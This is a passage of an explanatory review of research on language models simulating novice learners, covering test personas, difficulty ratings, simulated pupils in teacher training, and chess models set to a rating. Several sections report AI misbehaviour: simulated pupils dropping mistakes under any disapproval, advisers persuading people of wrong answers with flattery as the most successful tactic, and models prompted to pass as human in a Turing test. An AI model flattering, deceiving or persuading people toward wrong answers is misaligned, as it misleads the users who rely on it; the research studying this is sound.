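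Averaged across all 11 models, the role reduced the distance from the 50th percentile in both subjects and all three grades. In fourth-grade mathematics, the distance fell from 40.5 to 27.5 points. But no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every subject and grade. Some of the closest matches were accidental. Llama 2 13B, an older and weaker model, scored at the 48.6th percentile in twelfth-grade mathematics without any role, and telling it to act as an average twelfth-grader moved it further from the target, to the 66.5th.

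The researchers tried three wordings of the role. In the most detailed one, they told the model to decide whether an average pupil would answer correctly and, if not, to choose the wrong answer that pupil would most likely pick. This wording changed scores the most, but it did not always bring them closer to the average.

Even a model at the 50th percentile could get different questions right and wrong than real pupils do. Under the Rasch model, two people who answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which questions they got right. A simulated fourth-grader could therefore look average while missing easy questions and solving hard ones. A stricter test would compare the model's mistakes with the share of pupils who chose each wrong option, which the national assessment publishes.

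### Judging which questions are hard

A model that can't play a weak pupil might still be able to predict which questions pupils find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models, using questions from four exams whose difficulty was known from real test-takers. Each model saw a question with its correct answer and rated how hard it was. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the questions with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship.

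| Exam | Questions | Average correlation with human difficulty | Share of the hardest third (for people) that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 32.2% |

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models also rated most questions as fairly easy and used only a narrow part of the scale. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025) describes the same narrow range in GPT-4o's ratings, although those ratings agreed moderately well with difficulty estimates from item response theory.

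The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the human data, particularly among the most capable models. A test designer who consulted several models might therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation. Combining models sometimes helped. On SAT mathematics, averaging the ratings of the best 14 models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it. On the medical exam, adding models reduced the correlation almost immediately.

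Li and colleagues also told the models to rate questions from the viewpoint of a student with low, average or high proficiency. Any single viewpoint could improve or worsen the ratings. Averaging the ratings across proficiency levels raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers think averaging cancelled out noise, and they do not take the gain as a sign of successful simulation. Comparing this result with an average of several ratings from the plain prompt would show whether the viewpoints contributed to the gain.

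When the models had to answer the questions as a weak student, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 95.8% of the Cambridge questions right without a role and 95.7% as a weak student. GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing even rose, from 88.8% to 91.5%.

These changes are far smaller than some in the grade-level study, probably because the prompts differed. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. Its mathematics result fell sharply when it played a fourth-grader, but as a weak SAT student it scored 90.0%, compared with 89.5% without a role. Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would interpret the phrase. In tests on the Reverso benchmark, a one-sentence description had likewise made no difference.

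The models' difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of their own mistakes. Each model was scored on how consistently it rated the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest score, at 0.67.

### Weak writing and language learners' errors

Multiple-choice tests show whether a simulated pupil makes mistakes, but little about how the pupil works. An essay shows more, because a weak writer may have trouble with ideas, organisation, vocabulary or grammar. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) asked models to write essays that would earn particular scores on several such traits. They used nearly 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10, each scored by human graders.

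An automated scorer marked the simulated essays, and the researchers compared its marks with the requested ones using quadratic weighted kappa. This measure penalises large misses more than small ones, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.51 when the prompt described strong and weak writing for each trait, and 0.58 when it also included five real essays. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.19 and 0.28 with the same prompts.

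Prompts controlled the essays' content better than their form. Without example essays, Claude's agreement was 0.65 for storytelling but 0.31 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. To imitate weak writers, prompted models tended to add superficial errors without reproducing the sentence structure and organisation of real weak writing.

Fine-tuning on real essays and their scores worked much better than describing the scoring criteria in a prompt. Two small open-weight models went from almost no control over the level of their writing to a meaningful degree of it. Do and colleagues then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

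reward = average over traits of (1 − |mark − target| / range)

If the target for organisation is 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the essay gets a 4, that trait contributes 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 to the reward. This stage improved agreement with the targets on every trait. However, the same scorer set the rewards and marked the final essays, so some of the improvement may come from learning what affects that scorer's marks. The trained models' imitations of weak essays were still too polished.

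These were school pupils, and there is less evidence about people learning a foreign language. In the Cambridge English test, the weak-student prompt hardly lowered scores. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025), a benchmark, tests whether a model's errors resemble those of real learners. It pairs a learner's real error with an artificial one elsewhere in the same sentence. A model that has learned the kinds of errors learners make should assign a higher probability to the version with the real error, rather than treating both versions as acceptable.

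*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had five models write code with realistic logical errors and compared it with more than 74,000 student submissions to 37 exercises. All five produced a wide variety of errors, but they differed in how closely those errors matched real ones. Variety alone is easy to achieve, since a program can be broken in many ways that no student would think of. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best balance of variety and realism.

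### Children who have not learned about false beliefs

Milička and colleagues concluded in 2024, based on 1,296 simulated children, that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 could downplay their abilities to fit a persona. This is one of the best-known positive results, and it is older than most of these studies.

The children took two standard false-belief tests. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. A child who understands false beliefs says "the cupboard", but three-year-olds often say "the drawer". In the other test, the child finds that a candy box contains pencils and has to say what a twin sister who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. Most real children pass such tests by the age of four and a half.

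Milička and colleagues compared their simulated children with the course of development described in published research, including reviews that combine many experiments. They tested no children themselves and used transcripts of real children only as prompts. The comparison therefore shows whether performance improved with age roughly as it does in real children, but not whether a simulated three-year-old passed as often as a real one.

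Performance improved with simulated age, as it did in the choice task that Salewski and colleagues gave Vicuna. But GPT-4 usually gave the right answer about Maxi even when playing a one-year-old. In one conversation, a simulated one-year-old used baby talk but still correctly named the cupboard: "Cup-cup! Choco!" In another, a simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!" and the model added a note presenting this as the mistake a two-year-old would make. The model had explained the theory correctly earlier in the conversation, but here it mislabeled the right answer as the wrong one.

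This positive result is compatible with the later failures because the researchers tested a weaker claim, that simulated children of different ages differ in the way real children do. That can be true even if the younger simulated children are all more capable than real children of the same age. The tasks were also unusually easy to simulate, because each has one well-known wrong answer and psychologists have written at length about the ages at which children give it. Milička and colleagues think both tasks were probably in the models' training data. To simulate a fourth-grader on a mathematics test, a model must predict which of dozens of less famous questions the pupil would miss and which wrong answers the pupil would choose.

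The scoring may have helped too. The researchers calculated accuracy only from replies that gave either the correct answer or the expected wrong one, and analysed all the others separately. An irrelevant reply from a simulated toddler therefore did not affect the accuracy score.

GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the Maxi task rose gradually with age, while GPT-4's was high from the start. This difference was an early sign of later problems. The researchers suggest that post-training may have caused GPT-4's excess accuracy and recommend using a base model where one is available.

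### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues call the underlying problem the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable, and users then ask it to behave like someone with partial knowledge. When the model fails to do this, its fluent conversation can hide the failure.

Yuan and colleagues also blame vague descriptions. "A student who struggles with fractions" could mean many different students, so no one can tell whether a particular answer is faithful. They want the designers of simulated students to publish an "epistemic state specification" that lists the concepts and strategies the student can use, the misconceptions or gaps that cause the student's errors, and how this state changes with teaching. They define five levels, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

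| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite | The student is weak at fractions. |
| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors | The student can add fractions only if the denominators match. |
| E2 | Skills that change with progress through a course | The student can also add other fractions after lesson four. |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions that cause the errors | The student adds the tops and the bottoms separately. |
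| E4 | A state, and changes in it, fitted to data from real learners | The student's errors and rate of improvement come from pupils' records. |

The main advantage of a precise specification is that researchers can tell when a simulation has failed. The E3 student should answer 2/5 when asked for 1/2 + 1/3, and make the corresponding mistake on every similar problem. If the student answers 5/6, the model has used knowledge the student shouldn't have. An answer of 7 means the model is making random errors instead of applying the misconception.

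But listing what a student doesn't know does not stop the model from using that knowledge. An and colleagues addressed this by having a separate program decide whether each answer would be correct. The levels also describe how a simulator was built, not how well it works. A detailed list of misconceptions may not match the pupils it is meant to represent, so even an E4 simulator needs testing on answers its designers have not used.

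### Predicting a student from past work

Records of a student's past work can replace a general description of the student. The simplest method is to put some of these records in the prompt. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, did this with ratings from 321 high-school students in Japan. The students had answered biology questions and rated the feedback they received on a three-point scale for qualities such as clarity. Six models then predicted the ratings.

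Without examples of a student's own ratings, many of the models' predictions correlated at only about 0.1 with the individual ratings. Adding six examples from the same student helped every model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the highest correlation, 0.479, when it was also given personality information. The larger models could often rank the types of feedback fairly well for the group as a whole without examples, and adding examples sometimes made the ranking worse. A simulator that predicts a class's average opinion may therefore be poor at predicting an individual student's. These results concern opinions about feedback, and predicting those is a different problem from predicting mistakes.

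Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, organised each student's records into a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relationships between them. They collected 50 Python exercises from each of 100 students on a programming website, 40 to build the graph and 10 to test it. Their system worked in three steps:

1. A model identified the concepts in each past exercise, linked related ones, and marked whether the student had used each concept correctly. It then summarised the student's grasp of every concept.
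2. For a new exercise, the system found the five most relevant concepts and the past exercise that involved the most of them. The model used these to predict whether the student would succeed and, if not, what the mistake would be.
3. The model wrote code containing the predicted mistake, then revised it up to three times to bring it closer to the prediction.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether a student would solve an exercise. The alternative methods gave the model a past exercise (chosen for its similar wording or at random), an estimate of the student's general level, or both.

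| Model | Best alternative | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 51% |

The gain for GPT-4o is large, but the alternatives were weak. None did much better than chance, and those using Llama did worse than chance. Wu and colleagues did not compare their system with knowledge tracing, the usual statistical method for predicting a student's next answer, because it does not describe mistakes or write code. It would still have been a useful comparison for the prediction part of the task.

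The system was also sensitive to small changes. In tests on 15 students, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% with 10 past exercises to 94% with 40. But accuracy fell from 94% to 73% when the researchers showed it two relevant past exercises instead of one. They suspect the longer prompt contained too much irrelevant information.

It is less clear that the simulated code looked more like the students' own. An AI judge rated how well GPT-4o's code reproduced the student's errors, giving the full system 3.83 out of 5 and the best method without a graph 3.08. Ten undergraduates also rated the code, but only for the full system and the runner-up for each model. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 3.75 and the runner-up 3.70. The runner-up also used the graph, so this small difference reflects only how the model revised its code. Weaker students were harder to simulate than stronger ones, because a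 correct program is easier to reproduce than a particular person's mistake.

### Training on real learners' records

The third method is to fine-tune the simulator on learners' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English, and 15 mathematics students. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Few learners leave enough records to train a model on those alone, so the first stage used the combined records of 100 to 200 other learners in the same subject. The second stage made a separate version for each person, using about 1,000 records per chess player, 153 per mathematics student and 73 per language learner.

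Yang and colleagues tested the simulators on two abilities, using records held out of training. The first was reproducing the person's own response, which meant the same chess move, the same choice among four answers in mathematics, or an essay with a similar rate and mix of errors. The second was responding to teaching, which meant producing the correct answer when given a wrong one and a tutor's guidance. The table gives the scores out of 100.

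| Subject | Own response: baseline | Own response: GPT-5.4 | Own response: StudentSim | After guidance: GPT-5.4 | After guidance: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 45.4 | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
| English writing | 51.3 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | 49.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

The baseline is Maia-2 for chess and the untrained Qwen3-4B for the other subjects. GPT-5.4 had information about each learner in its prompt.

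Training helped most in chess, where there was far more data. The English results are the most direct evidence about language learners. GPT-5.4 matched the learners' errors no better than the untrained small model, which suggests that greater general ability doesn't help much with this task. StudentSim was only about five points better than either. In mathematics, its lead over GPT-5.4 was 2.6 points on about 990 answers. If one simulator was right and the other wrong on 30% of those answers, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The mathematics score also includes questions the students answered correctly, so it does not show how well either simulator predicts their mistakes.

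The scores after guidance are higher, but they do not measure how closely the simulator matches the student, because it gets credit for reaching the correct answer whether or not the real student would have understood the explanation. In chess and mathematics, a language model also wrote the guidance, so the real students never saw it. A simulated student that accepted every correction would score 100, even though it would be much easier to teach than most people.

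Yang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to train AI tutors, and a simulator that ignores guidance can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. To test this, they trained one chess tutor with StudentSim as the simulated student and another with GPT-5.4. Competitive players judged 90.5% of responses from the tutor trained with StudentSim to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for the one trained with GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for a tutor without this training.

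However, the reward for the StudentSim tutor also included a penalty for describing the board incorrectly and a score for following the intended teaching style. The GPT-5.4 reward had neither, so the better advice may be due as much to these additions as to a more realistic student. The players also rated only the quality of the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether real learners would improve by following it.

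## Simulated novices in conversation with people

A written test asks each question once, but a teacher follows up by asking how the pupil got the answer, giving a hint or setting a similar problem. Each follow-up is another chance for the model playing the pupil to use knowledge the pupil should lack. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils in conversations like these, and researchers have studied how well the models stay in character and how realistic people find them.

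### A pupil who cannot borrow

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, researchers from Columbia University and the Educational Testing Service analysed conversations between teachers and three simulated pupils. One pupil, Raphael, is a third-grader who has just calculated 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. In every column, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one. This gives the right digit in the ones column (5 − 4 = 1). In the tens column, he calculates 7 − 2 instead of borrowing from the hundreds and calculating 12 − 7, but both give 5. His only wrong digit is therefore the 3 in the hundreds column, which borrowing would have reduced to 2.

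The prompt also lists what Raphael knows. He has memorised subtraction facts up to 20, so he answers 18 − 9 correctly at once. He understands place value and carrying in addition, but he doesn't know how to borrow or how to check a subtraction by adding. If the teacher explains borrowing, he may follow her directions for the moment, but he has to return to his own method on the next problem. The exercise is meant to train teachers to find out how a pupil thinks, which they can't practise if the pupil drops the mistake.

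The model playing Raphael broke this profile in several ways. A teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's method gives 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. In another exchange, it correctly explained that it had gone wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time", a mistake Raphael shouldn't notice. It also said it didn't know what 120 − 70 was, even though Raphael's method gives an answer, 150.

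### Errors in the transcripts

The other two pupils are Cecilia, a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who thinks he must check all five properties of a mystery powder before he can identify it. The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 utterances by the three pupils. Human annotators had already marked the replies that violated a pupil's profile. The researchers used four language models to sort these violations by type, and settled by hand the cases where fewer than three models agreed.

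| Exercise | Pupil utterances | Violations | Too much knowledge | Too much self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 addition (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Grade 3 subtraction (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Grade 5 science (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages are shares of the violations, not of all utterances. The researchers chose these transcripts because each contained at least one violation, so the counts don't show how often simulated pupils fail in general.

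Most of Raphael's and Caleb's violations came from knowing or noticing too much, as one would expect from the competence paradox. These two kinds of excess competence account for at most 44.2% of Cecilia's violations. The rest included failures at tasks she was supposed to have mastered. GPT-4o played Cecilia and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two, so the difference could be due to the model or the exercise.

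### Replaying the failures

The researchers then tested whether the same situations would cause leakage again. They took cases in which Raphael or Caleb had shown too much competence and put the teacher's last question to several models, three times each, under four conditions. Every condition included the pupil's profile. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, broke the profile again.

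| Condition | What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | The teacher's question alone, reworded if it made no sense by itself | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History in the system prompt | The earlier conversation as part of the instructions, then the question | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original conversation | The earlier conversation replayed turn by turn, then the question | 88.3% | 37.3% |
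| Regenerated conversation | The teacher's side from the beginning, with the model writing all the pupil's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In the last condition, GPT-5 adjusted the teacher's lines when they no longer fitted what the pupil had said.

The single question produced the least leakage in four of the five model set-ups, so a test of separate questions would probably make a simulated pupil look more faithful than it is. However, part of the extra leakage in conversation may come from how the researchers chose the cases. Each recorded conversation had already led GPT-5.3-chat to a violation, so replaying it recreates the conditions of that failure. The recorded history may also contain earlier slips for the model to copy. When the conversation was regenerated without the recorded replies, leakage was only about 8 points higher than with a single question for subtraction and 12 points for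 science. These smaller increases are probably better estimates of the effect of conversation itself. The researchers suggest that the model has to balance keeping the misconception against answering the teacher's questions. It may also drift back towards the default assistant as the conversation goes on.

More capable models generally leaked less, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because it included only cases that model had already failed. Comparing GPT-5.5 with and without high reasoning effort is fairer, since neither setting had produced the original failures. High effort slightly reduced leakage on single questions but increased it in all three conditions that included a conversation.

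More reasoning had the opposite effect in Zhang's experiments with secrets, where it made Claude Sonnet 5.5 leak less. Thinking for longer may give a model time to notice that it shouldn't reveal a secret. But a model playing Raphael has to give a particular wrong answer, and thinking for longer gives it more chances to work out the right one.

Small differences in these results may not mean much. Four language models judged the new replies. The researchers checked about 200 replies on which at least three of the models had agreed, and reached the same verdict as the models on 81% of them. The models were also told that a person had marked the original reply as a violation, which may have made them more likely to find fault with the new one.

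### Whether pupils change their answers for the right reasons

Raphael isn't supposed to learn, but in many exercises the pupil should learn if the teaching is good. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated pupils give up a mistake only when the teacher addresses its cause.

Suppose a pupil says that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6 because she has added the tops and the bottoms separately. Targeted feedback tells her that she needs a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, perhaps one to do with multiplication. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. If the misconception is what produced her answer, targeted feedback should help her much more than the other two. The researchers measured this with a selective flip score:

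score = *F*_T − (*F*_M + *F*_G) / 2

Each *F* is the share of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback. The score is 1 if pupils correct themselves only after targeted feedback and 0 if the kind of feedback makes no difference. The table shows results on arithmetic problems for four of the seven models.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
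|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models that corrected themselves most often after generic feedback had the lowest scores. Do and colleagues conclude that these models respond to any sign of disapproval by solving the problem again with their own knowledge. It barely helped to tell the models to consider whether the feedback applied to their reasoning, and no score rose above 0.14.

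The researchers also asked each model to explain its wrong answer before giving it any feedback. Several of the stronger models clearly explained their answers in ways that matched the misconception, then abandoned the misconception as soon as the teacher responded. When Qwen3-4B switched to the right answer, it usually explained the correction by connecting it to the teacher's advice, even if the advice was about a different mistake. A trainee who misdiagnosed the problem could therefore believe the diagnosis was right.

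The test is somewhat harsh because the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, and more than one misconception can lead to the same answer. This might explain some confusion between targeted and misaligned feedback, but not why the feedback "that's wrong" worked nearly as well as either. The study also has no data from real pupils. Some children who hear that an answer is wrong will check their work and fix it, so a realistic score is probably below 1, but nobody has measured how far below.

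Whether giving in easily counts as a fault depends on the measure. A model that solves the problem again after any correction would do well on the guidance test that Yang and colleagues used, but would get close to 0 on the selective flip score.

Training can make simulated pupils more selective about which feedback they accept. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on invented replies in which the pupil accepts targeted feedback but questions or resists the other kinds. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a mathematics-teaching platform. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning that rewarded corrections after targeted feedback and penalized corrections after the other kinds raised the scores further in most cases. Part of the improvement carried over to the problem set a model had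 not trained on. But the models were learning the researchers' rule for how a pupil ought to respond, so higher scores don't show that they had become more like real children.

### What teachers noticed

In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) asked teachers how simulated pupils compared with their real pupils. They drew on MathDial, a collection of 2,861 text conversations in which 90 teachers helped GPT-3.5-turbo, playing a sixth-grader, with a word problem. The researchers also interviewed 12 of the teachers for an hour each.

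Right after the conversations, the teachers rated 79% of them as typical of a sixth-grader. These ratings may partly reflect how well the lesson went, because the pupil overcame the confusion in 83% of the conversations that teachers called typical, compared with 43% of the others.

In interviews, the teachers described more differences. Eight of the 12 said that the simulated pupils showed little emotion, whereas real pupils who are confused often become frustrated, afraid or embarrassed. Most of the eight thought this might be because they could only see text. Ten teachers found the simulated pupils attentive, without the range of interest they see in a real class. The simulated pupils' language was often too complex and technical for a child. One teacher said that "there was always a reattempt", but real pupils sometimes go quiet or give up.

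Teachers disagreed about how stubborn the simulated pupils were. Some pupils dropped their answer as soon as the teacher objected, which one interviewee said a human pupil wouldn't do. Others kept repeating the same solution, a complaint in 51 of the 377 written comments. Most interviewees didn't mind the repetition, because real pupils get stuck too. Neither kind of pupil gives the teacher much practice, because the quality of the explanation doesn't affect whether the pupil changes the answer.

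Martynova and colleagues also found that the simulated pupils wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, while real students contributed between 12% and 34% in records of mathematics classes and online language lessons. Those settings differ from one-to-one help with a word problem, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Teachers had called most of the simulated conversations typical, even though the pupils talked far more than real students do.

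Later simulators draw similar complaints. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) describes a simulated fifth-grader named Josh who has to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Fifteen trainee teachers each talked to him five times and sometimes found him inauthentic, for reasons such as "talking too much" and "being too smart". The first problem seems easier to fix than the second. Raphael's replies averaged 5.2 words, less than half the length of his teachers', but he still revealed knowledge he wasn't supposed to have.

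Expert judgement remains the main way to check realism in conversation. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), hardly any work has thoroughly examined how closely simulated students resemble real ones. One alternative is to have a language model guess which student is simulated, but it is unclear whether models can do this as well as people.

### More convincing than a real person

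In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a stricter test of realism, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 five-minute games of this kind with university students and paid online participants. Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

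| Witness | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

The persona still worked in longer conversations. In 15-minute games, judges chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time and chose Llama 56% of the time. The researchers had picked this persona because it did best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, so the results may not hold for a typical persona.

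A machine that behaved exactly like the people it competed with would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it must have differed from them in some way that made it seem more human to judges. Jones and Bergen explain that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges even chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A simulated pupil could likewise convince a teacher by matching the teacher's idea of a struggling child more closely than most struggling children do.

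Most judges paid little attention to what the witnesses knew. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reason they gave for their choice was the witness's style of language, at 27%. Yet judges who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were among the most often right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a person would, rather than to showing what they knew. The games can't show whether a real 19-year-old with the same background would have made those mistakes, because the persona didn't describe anyone whose answers the researchers could check.

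### Whether wrong advice sounds right

Listeners can also misjudge an adviser who sounds knowledgeable but is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser and revise their answers. In the first four discussions, some people had an AI adviser that always argued for the correct answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth discussion showed how much influence the adviser had gained or lost.

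When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that was not significant. People could not tell from the conversations alone which adviser to trust. Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In a separate experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

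These advisers were told to argue for a position but not to play experts, so the results show that a fluent model can be persuasive when it is wrong, but they don't show that an expert role adds to the effect. Other experiments come closer to testing presentation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when it explained them. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, though people's overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The researchers added this exploratory analysis after their main tests. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that the format of false medical information can change how credible people find it, and that experience with technology does not protect them.

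*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) compared explanations in different tones for film recommendations, for forming an opinion, and for predicting whether an offender would commit another crime, where the AI acted as an expert. Tone affected decisions differently in the three settings and influenced older people more.

The clearest evidence for an expert role comes from a chatbot that encourages breast cancer screening. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* compared a doctor persona with a breast cancer survivor persona, each in a polite and a direct version. The polite doctor scored highest for trust and for people's intention to use the chatbot. The experiment did not test whether people believed the chatbot when it was wrong. To find out whether an expert manner makes wrong answers more credible, researchers would need to give people the same right and wrong answers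 from an expert persona and a plain one, and check whether people believe the expert more even when it is wrong.

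## Chess models that play at a chosen rating

Chess gives researchers firmer evidence of simulated skill than conversation does, where a teacher has to judge by impression how much a simulated pupil knows. Ratings measure a player's strength, chess programs can grade every move, and much of what a good player notices, such as which pieces are under attack, can be worked out from the position by fixed rules. Researchers can therefore lower a model's simulated skill and check separately whether its moves get worse and whether it has lost track of the board.

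### Ratings, engines and models of human play

The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating) / 400))

The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that some players on one chess website are 2,600 points apart, or 13 times that gap. Ratings can be compared only within one pool of players, so a player rated 1,500 on one site may be stronger than a player rated 1,500 on another.

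Chess engines, programs built to find the best move, play far better than any human and can serve as examiners. The engine Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn. The website Lichess converts that score, *c*, into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · *c*))

A player who is one pawn ahead has a 59% chance of winning. In an even position, losing a knight, which is worth about three pawns, cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 25%.

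Engines are less useful as simulated people. Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish, at three settings, matched 36% to 37% of the moves of players rated up to 1,600. Their own model, Maia-2, matched 51.7%. The Maia series began with *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), where the goal was to predict the move a person of a given rating would make, including mistakes. The first Maia had nine networks, one for each rating level from 1,100 to 1,900. Maia-2 replaced them with a single network for all ratings. Its successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 matches 52.0%, according to *Chessformer*. No model can get close to 100%, because the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

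A model can match individual human moves well and still play whole games at the wrong strength. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* with Allie, another model trained on human games. Several versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The basic version of Allie, set to its opponent's rating, performed like a 1,134-rated player against people rated about 1,100, but only like a 2,136-rated player against people rated about 2,500. Adding a search through possible future moves raised the latter figure to 2,528.

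Allie without search imitates beginners well but falls short as an expert, the opposite problem from the chat models that could not play weak pupils. Its training rewarded it for predicting beginners' real moves rather than correcting them. But strong players calculate several moves ahead, which seems hard to imitate in a single pass through a network.

### Skill estimates learned from game transcripts

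Allie and Maia receive the rating as an input. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied models that had to infer it from the moves. Karvonen trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games, each written as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character, and the text contained neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes read the contents of each square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy.

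According to the theory of author inference, a model infers what kind of author is writing, so this one should also have learned to estimate how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell from the activations between turns 25 and 35 whether White was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network of the same design with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, presumably because even random activations contain some information about the moves. The difference of about 21 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the model had learned than the 90.5% alone.

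The task was fairly easy because it left out everyone rated between 1,550 and 2,050. When the probe estimated exact ratings instead, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network. Inferring skill from only a few moves is also difficult for other methods. The system in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorted players into seven skill groups using each player's first eight moves and was right at most 31.7% of the time.

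To find out whether the model used its estimate, Karvonen built a steering vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones:

*v* = average activations in strong players' games − average activations in weak players' games

*x*′ = *x* + α · *v*

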